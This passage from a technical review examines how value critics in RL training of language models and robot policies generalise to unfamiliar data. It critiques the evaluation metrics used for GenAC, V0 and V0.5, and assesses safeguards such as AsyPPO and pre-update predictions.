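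Seven of the 11 models in the routing test scored below 0.25 on GPQA, worse than guessing among four options. Many of their responses probably contained no valid answer, perhaps because they reached a length limit. This would also explain why Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which reasons at length, solved only 2% of AIME 2024, while the Instruct model of the same size solved 28.7%. If so, a critic tested on such a policy partly has to predict which responses will finish within the limit.

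### GenAC on MATH500, AIME and GPQA

Shan and colleagues tested transfer with critics of a single policy, Qwen3-8B-Base. They trained a standard critic and GenAC's reasoning critic on the maths collection DeepScaleR, then scored both on the easier MATH500, the harder AIME 2024 and the science questions in GPQA.

Shan and colleagues tested the critics on partial solutions. They sampled one response to each of 1,024 held-out DeepScaleR problems and cut the responses at natural breaks, which gave 14,190 prefixes. They used 16 continuations from each prefix to estimate its reference value. To reach a similar total on the other sets, they sampled 2 responses per problem for MATH500, 30 for AIME and 4 for GPQA. The table gives the mean squared errors.

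| Test set | Shift, in their terms | Standard critic | Reasoning critic | Difference | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | None | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 0.0135 | 20.3% |
| MATH500 | Mild | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 0.0515 | 39.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Moderate | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 0.0275 | 52.5% |
| GPQA | High | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 0.0283 | 48.5% |

The DeepScaleR test problems were also new to the critics, so the first row shows how well the critics do on new prompts of a familiar kind.

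Shan and colleagues conclude that the reasoning critic's relative advantage grows with the shift, which they think suggests that the critic relies on transferable patterns rather than memorisation. The percentages fit that trend only roughly, since the reduction is smaller on GPQA than on AIME. In absolute terms, the gap is largest on MATH500, which they consider the mildest shift.

Surprisingly, both critics have a lower error on AIME than on DeepScaleR, and less than half their error on MATH500. The policy's low success rate on AIME is a plausible explanation, as the critics are unlikely to judge olympiad-level problems better than the kind they trained on.

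### How rare success lowers the error

Suppose a test set has 30 problems, as AIME 2024 does. The policy never solves 27 of them and has a value of 0.5 on each of the other three, so its average value is 0.05. The table compares four simple critics, counting those three problems as solved.

| Critic | Calibration error | Within-policy AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.5 |
| Always 0 | 0.0250 | 0.5 |
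| Always 0.29 | 0.0801 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 for the 27 problems, 0.9 for the other three | 0.0250 | 1 |

Always predicting 0.05 gives a lower error than the reasoning critic's 0.0249 on AIME. Noise from estimating each reference value with 16 continuations would raise the constant's measured error to about 0.0241, which is still slightly lower. The real AIME values may be spread differently, so the reasoning critic may still be better than a constant, but its error of 0.0249 isn't evidence that it is.

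The last critic in the table identifies exactly which problems the policy can solve, but it is so overconfident about them that its error equals that of a critic that always predicts 0.

*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) reports an extreme case of rare success. A 1.7-billion-parameter model did well on planning problems from its training domains but solved none of 500 problems from two new domains. Its syntax was correct and it rarely attempted impossible actions, but it looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. A critic that always predicted 0 would have had no measured error on these problems. Its AUC would be undefined, because there would be no solved problem to rank above a failed one.

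### What would establish transfer to AIME

A tester would first have to report the error of the best constant prediction on the same prefixes. A critic with a lower error must have used something in the problem or the partial solution. The tester should also report how well the critic ranks prefixes within the dataset, both across problems and within each problem, because a critic might detect when a solution has gone wrong but fail to distinguish hard problems from easy ones. Finally, comparing the critic's error with that of a critic trained on problems similar to those in the new dataset would show how much accuracy is lost because of the change of dataset.

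A critic whose predictions are 0.17 too high on average has a mean squared error of at least 0.029 from this bias alone, slightly more than the gap between the two critics on AIME or GPQA. The standard critic may rank these prefixes as well as the reasoning critic does, but its predictions may have kept the average level it learned on DeepScaleR.

The reasoning critic's instructions state the policy's average success rate on the dataset, which may also have helped it set the overall level of its predictions. Shan and colleagues don't say whether they updated this number for each new dataset. If they did, the reasoning critic had information that the standard critic lacked.

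The output format could also add to the gap. The reasoning critic can output exactly 0, which is correct whenever the policy has no chance of success, while a standard critic outputs an unrestricted number. If the standard critic's predictions for hopeless prefixes are scattered evenly around 0 with a typical error of 0.15, their mean squared error is 0.0225, and replacing negative predictions with 0 would halve it.

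Even so, comparing the two critics is more informative than looking at either error alone. Both judged the same prefixes against the same reference values, so rare success can't by itself explain the gap between their errors, and noise in the references adds the same expected amount to each. On all four sets, the reasoning critic's predictions were closer to the true values on average. It is still unclear whether it ranks new problems better or mainly gets the overall level of the values right.

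The size of the gap on AIME is uncertain because the 900 responses come from only 30 problems, and more responses to the same problems wouldn't remove that uncertainty. In the invented set, adding a fourth problem with a value of 0.5 would raise the error of the best constant from 0.0225 to 0.0289. Chance in training adds further uncertainty. When Shan and colleagues trained standard critics ten times with different random seeds, the errors on DeepScaleR varied sharply, but they report only one transfer figure for each type of critic.

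If the reasoning critic does rank new problems better, the cause could be the extra computation that written reasoning allows. Shan and colleagues trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that reasoning critics became more accurate with size, while standard critics hardly improved. If extra computation is the cause, the reasoning critic should have its largest lead on problems that take many steps to assess, even if they are familiar in kind. The AIME result fits this explanation because DeepScaleR includes AIME problems from earlier years, so AIME 2024 tests critics on harder problems more than on unfamiliar ones.

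### V0 on AIME and GPQA-Diamond

Zhang and colleagues trained V0 on problems from DAPO-Math-17k and applied it directly to AIME 2024 and 2025 and to GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 GPQA questions. They report that its within-policy AUC remained high and stable on both AIME and GPQA-Diamond. AUC avoids the weakness of squared error described above, because a constant prediction has an AUC of 0.5 however rare success is.

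But AUC doesn't measure whether predicted success rates are too high or too low overall, and the correct level differs greatly between these datasets. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solves 86% of MATH500 and only 27% of AIME 2025, so V0 could rank AIME problems correctly while predicting success rates that are far too high. *V0.5* acknowledges that V0 can give biased predictions for new or overly complex prompts, which a stable AUC doesn't rule out.

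V0 relies on the policy's past results to set the level. Its standard context holds 256 problems, more than the two AIME sets combined or GPQA-Diamond, so at least some of them presumably came from elsewhere. If these were the maths problems used in training, the policy's results on them would show how strong it is at maths but little about which science questions it can answer.

The AIME sets are also too small to estimate the AUC precisely. The calculation below assumes that the share of problems counted as solved is close to the policy's average success rate, and that the AUC is 0.7.

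| Policy and test set | Solved problems | Standard error of the AUC |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, both AIME sets | about 6 of 60 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, both AIME sets | about 17 of 60 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, GPQA-Diamond | about 83 of 198 | 0.04 |

For the weaker policy, a 95% interval would run from roughly 0.45 to 0.95, which is consistent with both random guessing and near-perfect ranking. A single AIME year would be even less precise. The GPQA-Diamond result is better evidence, though it covers only one new domain.

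### Separate critics and policy scores

A critic that predicts well in several domains hasn't necessarily transferred between them. Choi and colleagues, for instance, refitted POISE's probe for each dataset. The trivia probes described earlier were tested on a new domain, maths word problems, and ranked the problems little better than chance.

Researchers also cite the policy's scores on new benchmarks as evidence for claims about a critic. Zhang and colleagues used V0 to decide how many attempts the policy should make at each training problem. The policy then solved 50.2% of AIME 2024, compared with 41.0% after ordinary GRPO. V0 judged only the training problems, so this improvement doesn't measure its accuracy on AIME. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* describes DVPO's frozen critic as universal and supports it with chat benchmark scores, which don't measure the critic's accuracy on those benchmarks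 either.

A verifier judges only finished answers, so its success in new domains isn't evidence about critics either. In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues train one language model both to solve problems and to verify solutions. They report strong generalisation from easy to hard problems and to other domains, and rightly treat these as separate achievements.

### Agents and robots

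In *T1*, an agent's critic that had already trained on a separate set of tasks was useful on the main tasks from the start. This is some evidence of transfer, but only to new tasks within a domain, because both sets involve work in a computer terminal and the critic continued to train.

Robotics provides tests over a much wider range of tasks, but often with a different definition of value. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024), Ma, Hejna and colleagues define it as progress towards a goal. If an expert completes a task in a video of T frames, the value of frame t is

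V(oₜ; g) = t/T

where oₜ is the image and g is the goal. This describes how far the expert has got, not the chance that a particular robot policy will succeed. Accurate predictions are therefore evidence of transfer to new tasks, but not of an ability to judge different policies.

Generative Value Learning (GVL) prompts Gemini-1.5-Pro, with no robot-specific training, to estimate what percentage of a task is complete in each of 30 video frames. When the model received the frames in order, it tended to output steadily rising numbers whatever happened in the video. GVL therefore shuffles the frames and identifies only the first, so the model has to estimate progress in the others from their content.

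Ma and colleagues scored GVL's predictions with Value-Order Correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between the predicted values and the true order of the frames. They tested 20 videos from each of 50 robot datasets, along with 250 tasks for a two-armed robot. Most datasets had strongly positive scores, and GVL outperformed LIV, a model fine-tuned on videos of people, on the 50 datasets. Adding examples with known progress to the prompt improved the predictions, even when the examples showed people instead of robots.

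This is good evidence of zero-shot transfer, because the model's weights stayed fixed across many tasks and robots. But VOC is a suitable measure only if progress rises throughout the video. Suppose a robot lifts a cup, drops it, lifts it again and puts it in place, so that its true progress at five moments is 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. A critic that predicts these values exactly has a VOC of about 0.74, while one that just counts frames scores 1. Shuffling prevents GVL from counting frames, but a critic that receives the frames in order could still count them.

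Ma and colleagues also use low VOC scores to find poor demonstrations, and they acknowledge that some of the 50 datasets contain imperfect ones. A low score on a new dataset may therefore mean either that the critic failed to transfer or that the videos show poor demonstrations.

The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) likewise warns that tests based only on successful, steadily advancing demonstrations can't distinguish progress from elapsed time, and recommends including failures, reversals, pauses and recoveries. Some newer work does test imperfect behaviour. *World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, 2026) reports state-of-the-art results on expert attempts and on a benchmark of suboptimal ones.

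Other robot models adapt during the test. *VITA* trains in a single environment and generalises to a range of new tasks, but it updates a small part of its weights as it processes each video. The updates use no labels from the new task, and VITA's developers call the method zero-shot, although a stricter definition would require the critic's weights to stay unchanged.

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) is a more demanding test, with 2,792 recordings of 15 simulated and 20 real tasks. In the zero-shot track, models receive no demonstrations of the tasks and no task-specific training. The benchmark also tests changes of robot separately from changes in the scene's lighting, clutter and appearance, which lets researchers attribute a drop in accuracy to one or the other. However, the released models have different training data, so the tasks may be less new to some than to others.

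Several of the recordings are designed to expose shortcuts. After the same initial mistake, the robot either carries on, corrects the mistake, or tries to correct it and fails. A critic that rewards any corrective movement will give similar values to the successful and failed corrections. In other recordings, the robot repeats an action and returns to a similar-looking position, so a single image doesn't show how much of the task is done. The tester can also change the instruction but keep the same video, to check whether the critic measures progress towards the stated goal.

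Liu and colleagues found that models with strong scores for forward progress could still respond poorly when the robot undid its own work, and had trouble recognising a successful recovery. These weaknesses persisted with a different robot and in a different environment. A critic that scores well on forward progress in a new task may therefore still miss a setback, such as the robot dropping a cup.

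## What a critic's errors on new data do to training, and the safeguards in use

A critic's errors affect the policy through the advantages. Some errors only make the policy's updates noisier, while others push the policy towards worse choices. The effect depends on whether the prediction is independent of the response it helps to evaluate, and on how much of the advantage comes from predictions instead of the final reward.

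### When errors add noise and when they misdirect

If the advantage is R − v(s) and the critic made its prediction v(s) without having trained on the response, an error in v(s) only adds noise, as with any baseline that depends only on the state. With a true value of V, the mean squared advantage is

V(1 − V) + (v − V)²

On the running problem, where V is 0.3, a perfect prediction gives 0.21, a prediction of 0.6 gives 0.30 and a prediction of 0.9 gives 0.57. With a prediction of 0.9, the policy needs roughly 2.7 times as many responses as with a perfect prediction for an equally precise update. *V0.5* proves a more general limit on the variance of the update, with one term proportional to the baseline's mean squared error and another for its bias.

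If the critic has already trained on a response, its error depends on that response's result, and the average update can shrink or reverse, as shown earlier. POISE swaps predictions between two responses to avoid this.

An error can also misdirect the policy when predictions replace part of the reward. Generalized Advantage Estimation, the usual method in PPO, controls this with a setting λ between 0 and 1. If n tokens follow the current one and there is no discounting, the advantage is

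Âₜ = −v(sₜ) + (1 − λ) Σₖ λᵏ⁻¹ v(sₜ₊ₖ) + λⁿR

where k runs from 1 to n. With λ = 1 the later predictions drop out, which leaves R − v(sₜ). With λ = 0.95 and 100 tokens still to come, the final reward has a weight of only 0.006, and the critic's later predictions supply almost everything else.

In the running example, the true value is 0.75 after substituting and 0 after expanding. Suppose the critic predicts 0.2 and 0.5. With λ = 0, the advantage is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 for substituting and 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 for expanding, so the policy learns to avoid the only approach that works. With λ = 1, the average update for that choice is still correct despite the same errors.

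Both Shan et al. and *T1* use λ = 1, so a critic that generalises poorly should mainly make their training slower or less stable, although PPO's clipping and any rescaling of the advantages keep the critic's errors from cancelling exactly.

### Does a better critic train a better policy?

Shan and colleagues give the most direct comparison for language models. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths problems for 200 steps with four methods that differ only in how they compute advantages. GenAC uses its reasoning critic, VC-PPO uses a standard critic trained on a fixed policy before the main run, and GRPO and RLOO have no critic. The scores are average percentages over six maths benchmarks.

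| Method | First run | Two further runs | Mean | Cost per step (PPO = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAC | 51.90 | none | 51.90 | 2.1 |
| VC-PPO | 50.39 | 51.23, 50.93 | 50.85 | 1.0 |
| GRPO | 50.22 | 50.16, 49.50 | 49.96 | 0.6 |
| RLOO | 49.93 | none | 49.93 | not given |

GenAC scores 1.5 points higher than VC-PPO's first run, but only about 1.05 points higher than the mean of VC-PPO's three runs and 0.67 higher than the best of them. Judging by the spread of those three runs, another VC-PPO run would reach GenAC's score of 51.90 about one time in 12. The lead over GRPO is more secure, since another GRPO run would reach that score only about one time in 40. GenAC was run only once, so its own variation is unknown.

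The gain is also concentrated in two small benchmarks. GenAC scores 3.8 points above VC-PPO's mean on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and 3.2 points above it on AMC 2023, which has 40. On the other four benchmarks taken together, GenAC scores slightly lower.

GenAC's critic uses a lot of computation because it writes about 300 tokens of reasoning for every 120 or so tokens of the policy's response. Shan and colleagues estimate that the whole run, including the critic's initial training, takes about 2.1 times the computation of VC-PPO and 4.5 times that of GRPO. They argue that GenAC makes up for this by learning from fewer samples and continuing to improve when VC-PPO levels off, but they compare the methods after equal numbers of steps. With equal computation, GRPO would have run for about 900 steps instead of 200. The researchers calculate that making five predictions per response instead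 of 33 would nearly halve GenAC's computation per step late in training, but they have not tested how this would affect the policy.

Shan and colleagues suggest that better generalisation helps explain GenAC's growing lead. They argue that the reasoning critic stays reliable as the policy moves away from its starting point, while the standard critic degrades. Both critics must generalise to new problems, because the training run makes only one pass through its 25,600 problems and the critics' initial training uses a separate set. Neither critic can therefore rely on success rates stored from an earlier pass.

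The GenAC run doesn't test how well the critic evaluates a problem from the prompt alone, because GenAC takes the value at the start of a response from the group's rewards instead of querying the critic. Any benefit from the critic must come from its predictions for partly written responses.

Other differences could also explain the gain. The reasoning critic was already more accurate than the standard one on familiar kinds of problem, it receives the policy's average success rate, and it uses far more computation. One could test the generalisation explanation by scoring both critics against fresh rollouts at several points in training and checking whether GenAC's lead grows with the standard critic's error. Without such a test, the result is modest evidence that a better critic trains a better policy, but it doesn't show that generalisation is the reason.

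A better-fitting critic doesn't always improve the policy. In the preliminary *T1* runs described earlier, the critic's explained variance improved but the policy's results didn't. *T1* attributes this to the limited information in the reward. If almost every attempt at a hard task scores zero, a critic that predicts those zeros accurately still provides no information about partial progress.

### Critics and unfamiliar robot tasks

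Robotics offers more direct evidence that a critic can affect how well a policy generalises. In *WCM*, Fei, Yu and colleagues (July 2026) studied vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. They trained these policies on simulated pick-and-place tasks, then tested them on unfamiliar versions that changed the visuals, the meaning of the task or its execution.

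With Flow-SDE, a variant of PPO for one family of these policies, success on unfamiliar tasks rose and then fell as training continued. Fei and colleagues also trained a policy with all the critic's predictions replaced by zero. When the two policies had similar success on familiar tasks, the one trained without a working critic did better on unfamiliar ones.

They present these two results as training curves. Their final scores, in per cent, allow a related comparison of methods that use a standard critic, no critic or their own World Critic Model (WCM).

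| Policy | Method | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Flow-SDE, standard critic | 78.8 | 39.3 |
| π0 | π-StepNFT, no critic | 79.2 | 50.4 |
| π0 | Flow-SDE with WCM | 84.4 | 51.5 |
| π0.5 | Flow-SDE, standard critic | 90.9 | 49.3 |
| π0.5 | π-StepNFT, no critic | 85.4 | 59.5 |
| π0.5 | Flow-SDE with WCM | 91.9 | 64.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | PPO, standard critic | 97.7 | 77.1 |
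| OpenVLA-OFT | GRPO, no critic | 94.1 | 60.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | PPO with WCM | 99.0 | 77.9 |

For the first two policies, the method without a critic beats Flow-SDE by 10 to 11 points on unfamiliar tasks. But for OpenVLA-OFT, PPO with a standard critic beats GRPO, which has no critic, by 16.5 points. A critic therefore doesn't always harm generalisation. The methods also differ in ways other than their critics.

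Fei and colleagues are cautious about the cause, writing that "overfitting may be linked to the critic model". They saw no such decline with WCM in the first 500 steps, but don't claim that it is immune.

The critic evaluates only the training tasks, so its errors on unfamiliar tasks can't have caused the decline. More plausibly, an overfitted critic gives poor advantage estimates on the training tasks, and the policy learns behaviour that works only there. However, setting the critic to zero also removes the baseline. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no rescaling, the policy then learns only from successful attempts, which might itself change how well it generalises. Replacing the critic with the policy's average success rate would remove the overfitting but keep a baseline.

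WCM takes several recent camera frames as input and learns to predict the next frame's internal representation as well as the return. Fei and colleagues varied the weight on the next-frame prediction task. Success changed by up to 10.6 points on unfamiliar tasks and 2.7 on familiar ones. Because only the critic's training objective changed, this is more direct evidence that the critic affects the policy's generalisation than the comparison between methods. But WCM uses features from the policy's network in these runs. If training WCM also adjusts those features, some of the effect may come through them rather than through the advantages, as in the Procgen agents that share a network between policy and critic.

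In Fei and colleagues' experiments on real robots, a critic that sees only one frame misdirected the policies trained with it, which tended to press the arm into the table when folding cloth and towels. They explain that reaching the height of the table usually accompanies a successful grasp, and a single image doesn't show whether contact with the table is helping. For one of the two policies, the training method adds the critic's prediction for the state several steps later to the advantage, so an inflated value at table height directly rewards moving there. With WCM, that policy folded 38 of 50 cloths instead of 32, and 35 of 50 towels instead of 33.

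### Predictions from before the update, and a trained start

The safeguards in use target different faults. *T1*, published in September 2026, keeps a response's own result from leaking into the critic's prediction for it by using predictions the critic made before its latest update. This doesn't undo overfitting to earlier batches, including anything the critic memorises about individual tasks over roughly three passes through the 15,000 training tasks. It also doesn't make predictions for unfamiliar tasks more accurate.

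Early in training, every task is unfamiliar to the critic. *T1* therefore trains the critic for one pass over a separate set of about 14,600 terminal tasks, then for two rounds of rollouts on the new tasks before the policy starts to change.

The earlier comparison of explained variance with and without this preparation overstates its benefit, because the two runs also used different tasks, starting policies and rewards. The unprepared critic predicted whether the agent solved the whole task, while the prepared critic predicted the number of automatic checks the agent passed, divided by 20. Tasks have a median of four checks and a maximum of about 35, so a critic can explain much of the variation in this reward by estimating how many checks a task has.

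The policies' scores have the same problem. On the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, the policy with the unprepared critic improved from 43.8% to 47.2%, and the one with the prepared critic improved from 49.4% to 64.0%. *T1* acknowledges that it has not isolated the effect of the reward. It has not isolated the effect of preparing the critic either.

*T1* also tried GRPO with the same tasks and reward. The policy solved 46 of the benchmark's 89 tasks at both step 10 and step 20, compared with 50 at step 10 of the main PPO run. Scores for a single checkpoint vary by about three tasks between evaluations, so this is weak evidence for the critic. A stronger, practical argument is that GRPO needs repeated attempts at the same task, which takes a lot of compute when an attempt can involve hundreds of commands.

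### Small critics trained on separate responses

*Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) replaces PPO's full-size critic with two small ones and averages their predictions. Both critics start from the same pretrained model, and when they train on the same data they make nearly identical predictions, so averaging them adds little. The method, AsyPPO, therefore trains them on different data.

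The paper is inconsistent about how it divides the data. According to the abstract, each critic trains on "disjoint prompt shards", which suggests that each sees only half of the prompts. Liu and colleagues kept that phrase in the abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference. In the method section, however, each critic trains on half of the responses to every prompt. Liu and colleagues warn there against dividing the data at random, because critics that learn from different prompts may disagree in unstable ways.

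AsyPPO's two critics train on different responses to the same prompts, so both can memorise how often the policy solves each problem. This division therefore limits overfitting to individual responses but not to prompts. If the critics trained on separate prompts, one of them would always be making a prediction for a prompt it had not trained on.

It also does not fully prevent leakage. The published algorithm updates both critics before it computes the advantages, so one of them has just trained on the response being scored. Suppose this critic's prediction has moved halfway from the true value to the response's result. The average of the two predictions has then moved a quarter of the way, so the average update is 25% too small, compared with 50% if this critic were used alone. Using only the other critic's prediction would avoid this, much as POISE's swap does.

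Liu and colleagues report that AsyPPO improved on ordinary PPO by more than 6% for a 4-billion-parameter policy and by about 3% for policies with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Peak memory fell by about 20%. Dividing the data between two critics also produced better policies than training both on identical data, which is the clearest evidence for this safeguard. Using four or eight critics didn't bring comparable further gains.

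AsyPPO's overall gains also come from using disagreement between the critics to change the policy's training. The method leaves out the advantages at the 20% of positions where the critics agree most, on the grounds that there is little left to learn there. It also stops encouraging varied choices at the 20% where they disagree most.

Two critics with the same pretraining and prompts can agree on an unfamiliar problem because they make the same mistake, and AsyPPO would then treat that part of the response as well understood. Measuring the critics' error against fresh rollouts and comparing it with their disagreement would show how often this happens.

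### Checking a prediction against fresh rollouts

*V0.5*, from March 2026, directly addresses unfamiliar prompts. It uses V0's prediction as the starting baseline, then samples a few responses and moves the baseline towards their average reward if the two differ by more than chance would explain.

Rewards are −1 for failure and +1 for success, so a prediction of 0.6 corresponds to a success rate of 80%. If v is the prediction and r̄ is the mean reward of k rollouts, the baseline b is

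D = max(0, (r̄ − v)² − 1/k)

w = D / (D + 1/k)

b = w·r̄ + (1 − w)·v

The term 1/k is the largest variance that the mean of k such rewards can have. If the squared gap between the prediction and the rollouts' mean reward is no larger than 1/k, *V0.5* treats the gap as noise and uses the prediction alone.

Suppose the prediction is 0.6 and one of four rollouts succeeds. The mean reward is (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5, and its squared gap from the prediction is 1.1² = 1.21. Subtracting 1/4 leaves D = 0.96, so w = 0.96/1.21 ≈ 0.79. The baseline is 0.79 × (−0.5) + 0.21 × 0.6 ≈ −0.27. The success has an advantage of about +1.27 and each failure about −0.73, before *V0.5* rescales them. With the prediction alone as the baseline, the advantages would be +0.4 and −1.6.

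The next table gives the expected squared error of three baselines for a prediction of 0.6 and four rollouts. Errors are on the scale from −1 to 1.

| True success rate | Prediction alone | Mean of four rollouts | *V0.5* baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 55% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 1.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

The combined baseline works very well when the prediction is right. When the prediction is badly wrong, the baseline avoids most of the damage but is still worse than one that ignores the prediction. The check often misses smaller errors. If the prediction is 80% and the true success rate is 55%, at least three of the four rollouts succeed about 39% of the time, and *V0.5* then keeps the prediction unchanged.

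*V0.5* can reduce such errors by sampling more responses. It continues while

k < 1/√c − 1/D

where c is the assumed cost of a rollout. With the published setting of c = 0.0039, the first term is about 16, which is also the maximum number of rollouts. In the example, the target is 16 − 1/0.96 ≈ 15, so *V0.5* would ask for more rollouts and the baseline of −0.27 would be provisional. If D is 0, sampling stops at four. To use the hardware efficiently, sampling also stops for the whole batch once fewer than a quarter of its prompts need more.

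Some leakage remains because each response's reward counts towards its own baseline. The proof that the update's variance is bounded assumes that it doesn't. For the three cases in the table, the average update is about 7%, 18% and 28% too small, compared with 25% for the plain mean of four. The method also checks only the value at the prompt, so it can't correct errors later in a response.

In training runs with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, *V0.5* reports faster progress than GRPO and DAPO on six maths benchmarks, and an improvement of more than 10%. Even without extra sampling, its method did better with groups of four or eight rollouts than GRPO did with 16. *V0.5* kept the number of rollouts per step constant, so groups of four cover four times as many prompts per step as groups of 16. The extra prompts could account for part of the gain, and a GRPO run with equally small groups would help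 to measure their effect. The GRPO runs also included a small penalty for moving away from the original policy, while the *V0.5* runs did not. The comparison per step excludes V0's own training, which took about 40 hours on 128 GPUs.

Training failed to converge with one or two rollouts per prompt. *V0.5* attributes this to good predictions being rejected by chance. Suppose the prediction is 0.8, equivalent to a 90% success rate. With one rollout, a failure differs from the prediction by 1.8, which exceeds the tolerance of 1/√k = 1, where k is the number of rollouts, and the baseline drops to about −0.44. With four rollouts, one failure leaves the mean at 0.5, which differs from the prediction by 0.3 and is within the tolerance of 0.5.

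This explanation is less convincing for two rollouts. One success and one failure only just exceed the tolerance, so the formula lowers the baseline only from 0.8 to about 0.63. With a single rollout, leakage makes matters worse. The baseline depends so heavily on the reward it is compared with that the average update is about 62% too small, even if the prediction of 0.8 is exactly right.
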